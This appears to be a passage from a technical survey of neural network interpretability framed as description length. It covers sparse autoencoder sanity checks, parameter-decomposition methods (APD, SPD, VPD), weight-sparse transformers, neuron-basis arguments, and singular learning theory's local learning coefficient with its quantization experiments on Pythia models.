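In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary but kept the trained network, a 2-billion-weight Gemma model. In one version, the entries could move only slightly from their random starting directions. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test that edits facts by changing entries. In another version, the entries stayed completely random, and the dictionary explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained one.

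Description length separates a trained dictionary from a completely random one if it includes the bits needed to send the reconstruction error. Both dictionaries had about 160 active entries, so their codes are about equally long. If the error is spread evenly, the random dictionary needs about 0.74 more bits for each of the 2,304 activations, or 1,700 bits per token, to reach the same accuracy. The random dictionary itself takes almost no bits to send, because the receiver can regenerate it from a seed, while the trained one takes about 1.2 billion bits. The trained dictionary therefore gives a shorter total description only after about 700,000 tokens. This is a rough estimate, but the difference is much clearer than the one in the interpretability scores.

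Even so, a low error does not mean that training has found the right dictionary entries. Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four popular dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

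### Different sizes, different entries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true basic concepts. Using GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some entries lowered the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Others raised it because they duplicated what was already there.

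Larger dictionaries were more complete, but their entries were often combinations of simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's entries, and it split an entry for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain this with the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each color and each shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one.

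Which of the two dictionaries gives the shorter description depends on the code. Suppose all nine combinations are equally likely. If the sender codes every entry separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, each activation takes 5.5 bits with the six-entry dictionary and 4.5 with the nine-entry one. But a sender who knows that there is always exactly one color and one shape needs only log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits with either. The six-entry dictionary then gives the shorter total, because the dictionary itself takes fewer bits to send. A crude code can therefore favor entries like "blue square" for reasons unrelated to the network.

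The best dictionary size also depends on the tolerance and on how many tokens the dictionary's description length is spread over, so the shortest code varies with the purpose and no single list of concepts is correct. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for someone who needs a tool, but it means giving up the idea that the entries are the network's own units.

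Two dictionaries of the same size can differ if they are trained from different random seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionary designs, all with about 32 active entries, on a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The design with the lowest error explained 96% of the variance but had the lowest agreement between runs on one of the two measures.

### Pricing the whole message

More recent work has started to count the parts of the message that the simple bound leaves out. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, did this for DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They first degraded its activations to find how much error the model's uses could tolerate. Classifying images and marking out objects hardly suffered until the error reached about 20% of the variance, while estimating depth needed it to stay at about 10%. Then they measured the length of the message at a fixed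 error, as the sum of four costs:

- identifying which entries are active
- sending their strengths
- sending what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, down to the allowed error
- sending the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens that share it

They used this total to compare ordinary dictionaries with ones whose entries are blocks of several directions. Blocks suit concepts that vary continuously, such as the angle of a curve. An ordinary dictionary needs many separate entries to cover all the angles, while a single block covered them all in their experiments on InceptionV1, an older image model. Blocks also take fewer bits to identify. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits.

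Larger blocks leave less error to send but require sending more strengths. For one of the three designs Fel and colleagues tested, the total description was shortest with blocks of two to four directions, at every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tried. Another design did best with one to three. The differences near the minimum were small, and they trust the advantage of blocks more than any particular block size. Blocks weaken independent additivity a little, since people have to understand the directions in a block together, but Ayonrinde and colleagues already allowed for groups of this kind.

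These methods train many dictionaries and then pick the one with the shortest message, which takes a lot of compute. Another option is to penalize message length during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training objective with separate penalties for the error, for the strengths and for using an entry at all, and interprets them as three code lengths.

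Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two codes with the same number of active entries and the same squared error can preserve different information. He trained dictionaries on GPT-2's activations to keep as much as possible of what a simple linear predictor could read from them. These dictionaries lost about 11% less of that information than ordinarily trained ones, with practically the same squared error and number of active entries. But they did worse on a test of whether GPT-2, running on the reconstructed activations, still picked the right name to complete a sentence.

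Ayonrinde and colleagues instead let the sender set the tolerance on GPT-2's loss when the rest of the network runs on the reconstructed activations. This is probably better for explaining a network, because it weights errors by how much they affect what the network does.

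## Splitting the weights into parts with short descriptions

A dictionary can give a short code for the activations of a network with random weights, so such a code may reflect the text more than anything the network learned. Some researchers have therefore turned to the weights, which, together with the fixed operations between them, carry out the computation that produces the activations. The interpretability company Goodfire compares the weights to source code. Finding a direction for "Paris" in the activations shows that a network represents Paris, but not how it builds or uses that representation.

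*Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that splitting the weights neuron by neuron, the obvious choice, gives a perfectly accurate description but a needlessly long one, because a neuron may serve several purposes and a single purpose may need many neurons. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for different parts.

### Parts that add up to the network

APD relies on the idea that a network uses only some of what it has learned on any one input. A network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue probably doesn't need it to close a bracket. If one part of the weights holds that fact, removing the part should change the output when the fact matters and leave it alone otherwise. The parts have to meet three conditions:

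1. They add up to the original weights. Each part is a full set of weights with the same layout as the network, though many of its numbers may be zero.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Each is as simple as possible, which here means that its matrices have low rank.

A rank-one matrix takes the component of the incoming activations along one direction and writes it along another. A matrix of rank r needs r such pairs of directions.

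The last two conditions come from a code. For each input, the sender lists the parts in use. Naming one of C parts takes log₂ C bits, and giving its strength takes α bits for each unit of rank, so the length for an input x is

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank), summed over the parts in use.

Suppose there are 1,000 parts and α is 7. Two rank-one parts take 34 bits if the sender lists them separately and 24 if they form a single part of rank two. Merging two equally common parts shortens the description when each appears alongside the other more than about 58% of the time. If α is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and if α is very large, nothing merges. The researcher therefore decides how finely the method splits the network by choosing α.

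Nobody can minimize this length directly, because counts and ranks change in jumps, and training needs quantities that change smoothly. APD trains on three substitutes:

| Term | What training lowers | What it stands for in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights | The leftover weights, if the sender codes them as random noise |
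| Minimality | Difference between the network's output and the output of the k most important parts alone | log₂ C for naming each part in use |
| Simplicity | A penalty that pushes down the rank of the parts in use | α for each unit of rank |

To find the k most important parts, APD uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change without each one.

The first test was a tiny network that squeezes five input features into two numbers and then restores the features. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the right answer is five parts, one per column. APD found all five, with almost exact directions but lengths about 11% too short. In a second network, 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, and APD found a part for each function. It also found a part for each function when the neurons were spread over two layers, but made more mistakes.

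### Parts that can be removed in any combination

A decomposition can score well on all three terms without describing how the network works. Someone could train a separate expert network for each task, use the experts as parts, and add a final part so that the parts sum to the original weights. Only one expert is in use at a time, and it reproduces the original output. With one made-up part for every training input, the decomposition is a lookup table stored as weights.

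*Interpretability in Parameter Space* excludes such cases with a stricter definition of unused parts, under which removing them wholly or partly, in any combination, must not change the output. The made-up experts fail this test because the output stays the same only when all the unused ones are removed together. Independent additivity plays a similar role for dictionaries. Neither condition concerns length, but both exclude descriptions that are short and useless.

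APD only estimated whether its parts met this condition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tests it by sampling. The method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, possibly more of them than the matrix's rank. Small helper networks predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. During training, every piece is multiplied by a random number between g and 1, and the result is optimized to reproduce the original output while a penalty pushes the g values down. The lower a piece's g, the more it can be scaled down, from not at all at g = 1 to completely at g = 0.

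Rank-one pieces also take less memory than APD's parts. APD stores a full-size set of weights for every part, so 10,000 parts of a network with 28 million weights would require storing 280 billion numbers.

On the five-feature network, SPD recovered the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 1%. It also handled a version with an extra matrix in the middle that passes the two numbers along. SPD had 20 pieces available for each matrix and used seven in total, five for the features and two for the extra matrix. APD failed on this network.

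The two methods split the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions differently. APD split the matrix that connects the neurons to the output into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found what looks like a single part of rank 50 that every input uses. For an input that needs one function, with α = 7 and C = 100, the formula gives a description length of about 21 bits for APD's split (if its parts have rank one in each matrix) and about 370 bits for SPD's.

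Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless think that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because k was poorly chosen. Their reason is that SPD's parts match the original computation more closely. The geometry supports this view, because a hundred patterns of activity over 50 neurons have to overlap. A part meant for one function also responds to others, so removing it changes the outputs of those other functions. The much shorter description therefore fails the removal test, at least if the test is exact.

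### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version, VPD, to all of a four-layer language model except the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The model has 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside those tables.

VPD makes two main changes. First, in addition to random removals, which rarely hit the worst combination, it searches for the partial removals that do the most damage and trains against them. Second, it penalizes how often each piece is used, because one rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece is active on 1,000 tokens, 500 for each job. Splitting it in two doesn't change the number of active pieces per token. But the new penalty is n log₂(1 + n) for a piece used n times, so splitting lowers the total from 9,967 to 8,969, or about one bit per use.

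The result was 9,972 live pieces, about 205 of which are used on a typical token. Each piece has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the full set has 15 to 38 million, roughly as many as the network's 28 million weights. The saving is per token, because the 205 pieces in use have only 1% to 3% as many numbers as the weights.

All the pieces together have a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the pieces in use on each token raises the loss to 2.94, an increase of about a third of a bit per token. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training compute.

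The parts hold up worse when a search looks for damaging removals. After 20 steps of search, the altered model's loss was about 1.2 bits per token higher. After 320 steps the increase was 58 bits, far worse than guessing at random among the 50,277 tokens, which gives a loss of 15.6 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a strong search can add up tiny amounts of interference from thousands of unused parts and so rule out a sensible decomposition. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals people would make in practice. That is reasonable, but it makes the test depend on what the decomposition is used for.

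Many of the pieces have recognizable functions. In the second layer, one responds to "it" and another to verbs such as "is", and together they detect an "it" followed by such a verb. Attention layers run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and researchers usually study one head at a time. Here two pieces, each used on more than 96% of tokens, together make the layer attend to recent tokens across several heads. Removing their joint contribution eliminated that attention in every head that had much of it.

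VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). The transcoders they compared it with, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate what a layer computes, used nearly every entry they had. VPD also lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on matched objectives.

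Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what the model needs to process a chosen set of inputs and leave the rest of each weight matrix in one catch-all part. For CSS, the language that styles web pages, they extracted 1,638 pieces from the same four-layer model using about 7% of the compute. With only those pieces, the model predicted CSS fairly well and other languages badly.

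They also tried a larger model with 12 layers, which completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions of two pairs of pieces made the model give each library the other's abbreviation, while its predictions on most other text barely changed. They tried no other pairs, and training had not optimized for swaps, so this is better evidence than a low reconstruction error, though it covers only one short, memorized association.

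A more basic limitation is that even a short list of the weights in use doesn't explain what they do together. Any 205 pieces form 20,910 pairs, and pieces can interact whenever they feed the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues call their objective a proxy for what they really want, the description length of the whole computation. They have preliminary signs that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

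### Training for small circuits

Researchers can also train a network to have small parts from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) trained transformers with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, it then pruned away everything the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the network was using it.

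Forcing more weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable, which a comparison of models with equal loss does not show. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

The weights themselves have a much shorter description. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, it takes about 11 bits to specify its position and 32 to specify its value, compared with 32,000 bits for a thousand ordinary weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually.

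None of this explains a network already trained in the ordinary way. The OpenAI team partly addresses this problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with linear maps that translate between the two at each layer. The sparse model may still compute the same results in a different way.

### Are neurons already the parts?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The best-known evidence against using neurons was one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a sign that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they run short of neurons. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons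 in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

If this is right, the sender can send much less, because a receiver who has the network already has its neurons. There is no dictionary to send and no reconstruction error. The sender only has to specify which neurons matter on each token and describe what each one does.

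Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 35 billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks, the loss rose by 2.9%.

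*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Describing which neurons are in use therefore takes about 28 times as many bits per token in the largest model as in the smallest.

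Each neuron also has to be described, and the length of its description depends on whether people look at what activates it or at what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at contributions. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights helps produce the word "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when the question is who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its inputs look unrelated, but "adds John" describes both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one purpose, because a neuron could still have unrelated jobs at different times. According to inneratom-ai, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, counting a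 neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

Outside reactions were mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Potts, Hilton and Cammarata could all be right, since readable neurons would still leave billions of interactions to explain. The neuron findings also cover only the layers that process each position separately. Attention has no comparable units, and the pieces VPD found there were spread over several heads.

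### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete search may not produce a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behavior and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several algorithms passed the usual causal tests on one network, and some algorithms matched the network in more than one place.

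Minimizing description length removes some of this ambiguity. The extra matrix in SPD's five-feature network passes two numbers along unchanged, so it can be split equally well along any pair of perpendicular directions. A code that allows rank-two parts can describe the matrix as one part, without specifying which pair to use.

In other cases, which description is shorter depends on the code. The function "exactly one of a and b" can be described as "a or b, and not both" or as "a and not b, or b and not a". If the code offers only "and", "or" and "not", the first takes four operations and the second takes five. If the code also has a single operation for "x and not y", each takes three. With descriptions this short, the choice of code matters more than the difference in their lengths.

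Real decompositions vary too. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on the same language model from different random seeds, the best-matching pieces had average similarities of only 0.48 for their output directions and 0.51 for their input directions, where 1 means identical. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decompositions agreed much better. The full decompositions may disagree because many of them are almost equally short, or because training stops before it reaches the shortest, and we can't tell which from the similarity scores.

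Comparing the lengths of two decompositions would help only if the gap were large, because the gap depends on the choice of α. Raising α from 7 to 8 adds one bit for every rank-one piece in use, so a rival that used 180 pieces per token where VPD uses 205 would gain a 25-bit advantage on every token from that change alone. Under the usual link between lengths and probabilities, a lead of just 10 bits makes one description about a thousand times likelier than the other.

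## The local learning coefficient and how far weights can be compressed

The length of a decomposition depends on α, the penalty a researcher chooses for each unit of rank. The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory leads to a measure without such a penalty. A sender doesn't need to transmit a network's weights exactly, because many nearby settings of the weights do the task almost as well. The more of these settings there are, the less precisely the sender has to specify the weights, and the fewer bits that takes.

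### How fast the acceptable weights run out

Take a network that training has brought to a minimum of the loss, and choose a region around its weights. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in that region whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If they fill a fraction 2^(−20) of the region, it takes 20 bits to point to them. As ε shrinks, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

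where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from a coefficient that Watanabe had defined for a whole class of models. When m is 1, the number of bits is λ log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. Each halving of the tolerance then costs λ more bits.

Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and training has set both to zero. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the acceptable weights form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w₁⁴, the strip has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

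| Loss | Volume shrinks as | λ | Bits at ε = 2^(−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 | 10 |
| w₁² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 5 |
| w₁⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2.5 |

These figures leave out the constants, which are small here (the disc actually takes 10.35 bits). The log factor can matter more. If the loss is w₁²w₂², the acceptable weights form a cross along both axes, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 2^(−10) the cross covers about 14% of the square, so it takes 2.8 bits to specify, rather than the 5 that λ alone gives.

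### Why networks fall below half their weight count

In classical statistics, the loss curves upward like a bowl in every direction around its minimum. The acceptable weights then fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. With d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and each weight contributes one half. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction, the ellipsoid is ten times narrower in that direction. Specifying the weights then takes 3.3 more bits at every tolerance, but λ doesn't change.

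Neural networks break this rule because their weights can often change without affecting what the network computes. If two weights matter only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect, so the pair contributes 1/2 to λ instead of 1. If a neuron's output has no effect on later layers, its incoming weights contribute nothing. Statisticians call such models singular, and *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) notes that their λ can be anything above zero up to d/2. λ also depends on the data, since weights that a network uses only for French are free to vary if the loss covers only English text.

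Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of weight coordinates. This is an advantage over the number of nonzero weights or the rank, which can change when the same network is written in different coordinates.

### A code built from volumes

Urdshals and colleagues used the volume law to prove a theorem about two-part codes. The sender and receiver share an architecture, which is the layout of a network without its weights. The data are n points drawn independently from a distribution q that some setting of the weights reproduces exactly. A code's redundancy is the number of bits it uses beyond what a sender would need if both parties already knew q. Theorem 1 is that a two-part code exists with redundancy

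R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. **Grid.** The two parties agree on a finite list of distributions, spaced so that everything the architecture can produce lies within ε of some entry. Distance here means the extra bits per data point that a sender wastes by using the wrong distribution.
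2. **Volume.** They give shorter codewords to entries that more weight settings reproduce to within the tolerance, treating each entry's share of the settings as its probability.
3. **Code length.** The sender picks the entry closest to the best fit and sets ε proportional to 1/n. The mismatch then wastes about 1/n of a bit on each of n data points, which stays bounded in total. By the volume law, the codeword has length λ log(1/ε), which is λ log n plus a constant.

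A grid spacing of 1/n best balances the length of the codeword against the bits needed to encode the data. Making the grid g times coarser shortens the codeword by only about λ log g but multiplies the extra bits needed to encode the data by about g. A finer grid lengthens the codeword and saves almost nothing on the data, since n data points can't identify the distribution more precisely than 1/n.

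With a million data points, each weight of a classical model takes about 10 bits to describe. For a network with an LLC of 500, the leading term is about 10,000 bits, whether the network has a million weights or a billion. But the remainder is bounded only as the amount of data grows, and it can increase with the number of weights. For a very large network, it may be much bigger than the leading term.

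The formula also describes a trade-off between fit and complexity. The total message length for a solution is about n times its loss plus λ log n. Suppose one solution has an LLC of 100, and another has an LLC of 1,000 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 bits per data point. The simpler solution gives the shorter message up to about 1.9 million data points, and beyond that the more complex one does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, where a network first memorizes its training data and only much later starts to generalize.

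The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including that data points are independent. Words in a text are not, and Urdshals and colleagues call this a severe weakness when the theory is applied to language. For pretraining, they get around it by treating each chunk of text the model reads at once as a single data point. Their theorem doesn't explain what a model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, though *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) has since adapted the LLC and its estimators to reinforcement learning.

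### Bits for each weight

Nobody stores networks with this code. Engineers usually shrink them by quantization, the kind of rounding that produced the 4-bit miniature transformer. Urdshals and colleagues connect this to the LLC with an informal argument. If the allowed values are a distance h apart, the settings that round to the same point fill a cell of volume about h^d. To be sure that rounding raises the loss by no more than ε, the cell around the trained weights should fit inside the acceptable region, so its volume can't exceed V(ε), which is about ε^λ. Setting h^d = ε^λ and spending log₂(1/h) bits on each weight gives

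b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

For a classical model, with λ = d/2, that is 5 bits per weight at ε = 2^(−10).

A rounding cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. When the loss is w₁², the formula gives 2.5 bits per weight, or 5 for the pair. But the first weight needs all 5 bits and the second needs none, so rounding both to the same precision takes 5 bits each. In a real network, the directions that don't affect the loss usually involve many weights at once, as with the two weights that matter only through their sum, so rounding the weights separately may waste far more bits.

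### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for a trained language model, so they estimate it by moving the weights around and watching the loss. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back a little toward the trained values and adds random noise. In theory, it visits each setting w with probability proportional to

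exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the trained setting, β controls how strongly the samples favor low loss and γ controls the pull back toward w*. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the samples' average loss exceeds the loss at w*.

This gives the right answer in the small examples. If the loss along some direction is w^k, with k even, and the pull is weak, the samples' extra loss averages 1/(k nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A direction that doesn't affect the loss gives 0.

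Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with nothing in between. Mathematicians know the exact λ for these, and the estimates matched it in networks with up to 100 million weights. There was no exact value to compare with for ResNet18, an image classifier, but training it with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. So the estimates can distinguish solutions with the same training loss, all else being equal. Exact values are still rare, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds on λ, and only for shallow networks.

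*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods, reports that standard SGLD can also give plausible but inaccurate results with no obvious warning sign. A version that adapts its step size to each weight, like the one Urdshals and colleagues used, at least fails visibly when the steps are too large.

### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues compared LLC estimates with quantization on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each copy, they rounded every weight to evenly spaced levels within a range chosen to keep the loss low, then found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply around there. It is generous, because a rise of 0.5 in natural logarithms is about 0.7 bits per token, roughly twice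 the loss VPD added by keeping only the pieces in use on each token.

Over a large part of training, the number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC. A separate line for each model accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits leave out some of the copies. Urdshals and colleagues also excluded everything after step 90,000, because the original training runs seemed unstable, and the step-90,000 copies of two small models, because their quantization method failed on them. A high R² is easier to get when the line is fitted only to the stretch of training where the points look straight.

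Two quantities that both rise during training will tend to correlate. The LLC rose smoothly with training in most of the models, and the plots of levels against training step look much like the plots against the LLC. Comparing different models would be more convincing, but the sampling settings differ with model size, and Urdshals and colleagues recommend comparing LLC estimates only within one model.

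The fit doesn't test the bits-per-weight formula directly either. The formula concerns the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, so if bits rise linearly with λ, the number of levels should rise exponentially. Over a short range, a straight line and an exponential would be indistinguishable. If a model went from 16 levels to 24, a straight line would give 20 levels at the midpoint and an exponential would give 19.6.

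A bigger problem is that the estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds. Putting an LLC of 500, a tolerance of 0.5 and 14 million weights into the formula gives 0.00004 bits per weight, while even two levels per weight take one bit. Some of the gap comes from constants that the formula drops, which are unlikely to be negligible at such a large tolerance. Some probably comes from errors in the estimates, since Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks as a serious problem. The experiments support the weaker claim that within one model, the copies with higher estimated LLCs are harder to compress.

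The pattern partly holds for other kinds of compression. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, copies with higher LLCs mostly needed more numbers, although the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight, but there was no clear pattern when every weight got equal noise. Removing attention heads made the loss curves too ragged to compare.

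*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume directly, rather than only how fast it shrinks, and needs far fewer samples than SGLD. This method is probably better at large tolerances, because the measured volume includes the constant that the LLC leaves out.

### How far the samples stray

The volume law holds only close to the trained weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether samples stay that close in a Pythia model with a billion weights. With standard SGLD settings, the samples typically moved the weights by three to seven times their usual size, and no run left the model's predictions roughly intact. With the smaller step size, the estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of 24 conditions, because the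 sampling had in effect trained the model further on the test batch. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to keep the samples close outweighed the loss, so the samples carried no information about it.

Urdshals and colleagues used a different sampler with a stronger pull, so this doesn't show that their estimates are wrong. But it does mean that anyone using the method on a large model should check how far the samples have moved.

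Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by changing one component at a time, either an attention head or a layer that processes each position separately, and keeping only changes that left the predictions nearly intact. Within this range, the loss was almost exactly bowl-shaped, so estimating the LLC amounts to counting the directions in which the bowl is steep enough to matter. The count kept growing as they raised β, which makes flatter directions count too. The directions range continuously from steep to flat, with no gap at which to stop counting. The LLC is a single number only in the limit of zero tolerance, so at any measurable tolerance someone has to choose the resolution, much as they have to choose α for a decomposition.

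### Is this the shortest code?

Urdshals and colleagues hope their results will help researchers evaluate the limits of compression. Their theorem shows that a code of a certain length exists, which gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. Establishing a limit would require a lower bound, a proof that no code can be shorter than a given length. They suggest their results could help protect a model's weights from theft, but working out the least data a thief would have to copy also requires a lower bound.

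Classical models do have lower bounds on redundancy. *About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets* (2014) explains that when a source draws n symbols independently from an alphabet of k letters, the lowest worst-case redundancy any code can guarantee grows as (k − 1)/2 × log n, or half a log n for each free probability. Urdshals and colleagues don't prove a matching result for singular models. Such a result would concern the source that is hardest for the code, which needn't resemble any particular trained network. No lower bound that grows with n can hold for every network separately, because the sender and receiver could agree beforehand to give one chosen distribution a one-bit codeword, and its redundancy would then be one bit however much data they sent.

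λ log n is exactly the leading term for one natural code, which gives each dataset the average of the probabilities that all the weight settings assign to it. *Evidence bounds in singular models* gives the expansion for this code, but another code may be shorter.

Both codes also require the receiver to already have the architecture. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, removed this requirement by allowing every program, as Kolmogorov complexity does. The Solomonoff distribution weights each program that prints the data by 2 to the minus its length. The code based on it is no longer than n times the loss, plus λ log n, plus a constant that covers the description of the architecture. This is again only an upper bound, since the best program may not use a neural network.

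The gap can be large. Suppose a network works best when one weight equals π − 3. Its λ is 1/2, so at a tolerance of 2^(−20,000) the volume code uses 10,000 bits for the weight's digits, even though a program of a few lines can compute them. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be specified, but it doesn't detect patterns in their values. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that some description-length measures for transformers reach the best possible compression, up to a constant, but only in the limit as the model's resources grow.

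### Bits and understanding

Decoding the volume code gives a receiver working weights but doesn't explain how they work, and the number of bits doesn't measure how hard they are to understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, associates a large LLC with a more complex solution, but complexity here means needing precise weights. For example, a model that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit has two weights, 1.8 and 32, and both have to be precise. Its LLC is 1, the highest possible for two weights, even though the model is easy to understand.

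The LLC may still help researchers decide where to look in a network. To test this, Ji and colleagues first identified which of the 144 components in the billion-weight Pythia model match closing brackets to opening ones, by removing or altering components and checking how its predictions changed. They found 26. Then they estimated an LLC for every component. The rank correlation between these estimates and the damage from removing each component was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

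They also followed the components through 154 saved stages of training. Outside the bracket circuit, the number of constrained directions in a component and the effect of removing it tended to change together, with a median correlation of 0.47. For the 26 components in the circuit, the median correlation was 0.09. Those components came to matter more mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, so the number of constrained directions reflected almost none of that growth.

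## Proof length as a measure of understanding

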